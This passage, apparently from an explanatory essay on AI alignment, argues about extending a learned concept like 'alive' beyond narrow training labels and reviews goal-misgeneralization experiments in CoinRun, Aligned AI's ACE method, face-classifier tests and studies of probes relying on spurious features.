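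- It never answers "yes" when the right answer is "no", although it may answer "no" when the right answer is "yes".
- It answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

The program can apply the second condition repeatedly. Every "yes" is correct, so the program can add the new case to the easy set and look for another reporter, which adds at least one more. If it can always find a model that makes this possible, the process can stop only when it has found every "yes". The program would then have used labels for a few deer and stones to determine whether viruses, frozen worms and self-copying programs count as alive. The researchers argue that extending a concept this far requires knowledge of what people value, which the labels don't contain. They conclude that no program can meet both conditions using only such labels.

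The researchers give the example of a robot surgeon that replaces a dog with its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy but would starve, because it couldn't live on ordinary food. Turning the dog around does it no harm, and a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. To identify which of these changes matter, the program needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds. They make the same point against a program that stops before it reaches strange cases, since it would have to identify which kinds of strangeness matter.

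One weakness is that the process may never reach the difficult cases, because a reporter could add one more ordinary deer in every round. The researchers admit that they haven't shown that the process converges, and they have no formal proof of impossibility.

A more damaging reply is that some cases may have no right answer. If there is no right answer to whether viruses are alive, the set of cases should leave them out. The finished process then handles only cases that have right answers, which is much less surprising. If the set includes viruses, there is little reason to believe the program can always find a suitable model, so the process may stop early.

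The steward may not need an answer for every case. A reporter could label some "unclear", and the steward could choose projects whose results are clear. Counting only what is alive on all three readings gives the marsh 100, the phages 5 and the programs 0, as the worst-case rule did. This protects the marsh, but the steward would never spend anything on a doubtful case, such as a frozen worm.

Even if the argument is sound, it rules out only a guaranteed, automatic extension from narrow data. People could still study the new model and locate the concept themselves, or add labels that give more information about what they value. A program could also extend the concept without a guarantee, and researchers have tested several such programs.

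### Experiments on extending a goal

Most of these tests use much simpler concepts than life. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents could miss it and carry on to the end of the level, because they had learned to move right rather than to get the coin.

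Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this in *CoinRun* with a program called ACE. It learned from the usual levels, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any information about rewards. From this it formed two hypotheses about the goal, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other, a person supplied a single bit of information by looking at one picture typical of each hypothesis and picking the correct one.

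| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging the two hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the hypothesis | 71.70% |

Asking did better than averaging, but averaging still helped. Averaging was easier here than it would be in the reserve, because both hypotheses offered a reward of 1 and the agent could try to satisfy both. In the reserve, the steward's readings have very different scales and compete for one budget.

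ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it forms its hypotheses. Armstrong and colleagues also didn't compare it with an agent trained on the true reward with the coin in random places. It is therefore unclear how many coins ACE missed because it had the wrong goal and how many because it played clumsily.

A simpler remedy is to vary the training examples. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level during training, and the agents then coped with coins anywhere in the level. The steward's makers might get a similar benefit from labelling a few mules and viruses, but the researchers had the advantage of already knowing that the coin's position was the misleading feature.

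Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, ran a test with photographs of faces. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face had "HAPPY" written across it and every other face had "SAD". The program also saw unlabelled photographs, and in 10% of them the word didn't match the expression. It learned one classifier for words and another for expressions, with a combined score of 0.925. Mostly random answers can score 0.75. Aligned AI told the program to look for exactly two classifiers, but nobody can tell the steward how many readings of "living" to expect.

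Franklin and colleagues recount the same kind of mistake in medicine, where a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in images had instead learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports a similar fault in probes, the simple classifiers researchers use to find a concept in a network's internal signals. Probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A probe for "living" might likewise detect fur or leaves rather than life.

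*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) varied how often pairs of concepts occurred together in the training data. Probes identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and did worse beyond that. A method called SSAE still worked even at a correlation of 1. In the examples used by the steward's makers, cells, metabolism and copying always occur together. If the SSAE result extends to such concepts, the makers could find a separate signal for each, though they would still have to say which one they cared about.

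*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares ways to correct a classifier that relies on a misleading feature. All but one of the methods need labels showing which examples have the feature, so somebody must already know what the feature is. The steward's makers could supply such labels for viruses and self-copying programs today, but not in 1820, when nobody knew of either.
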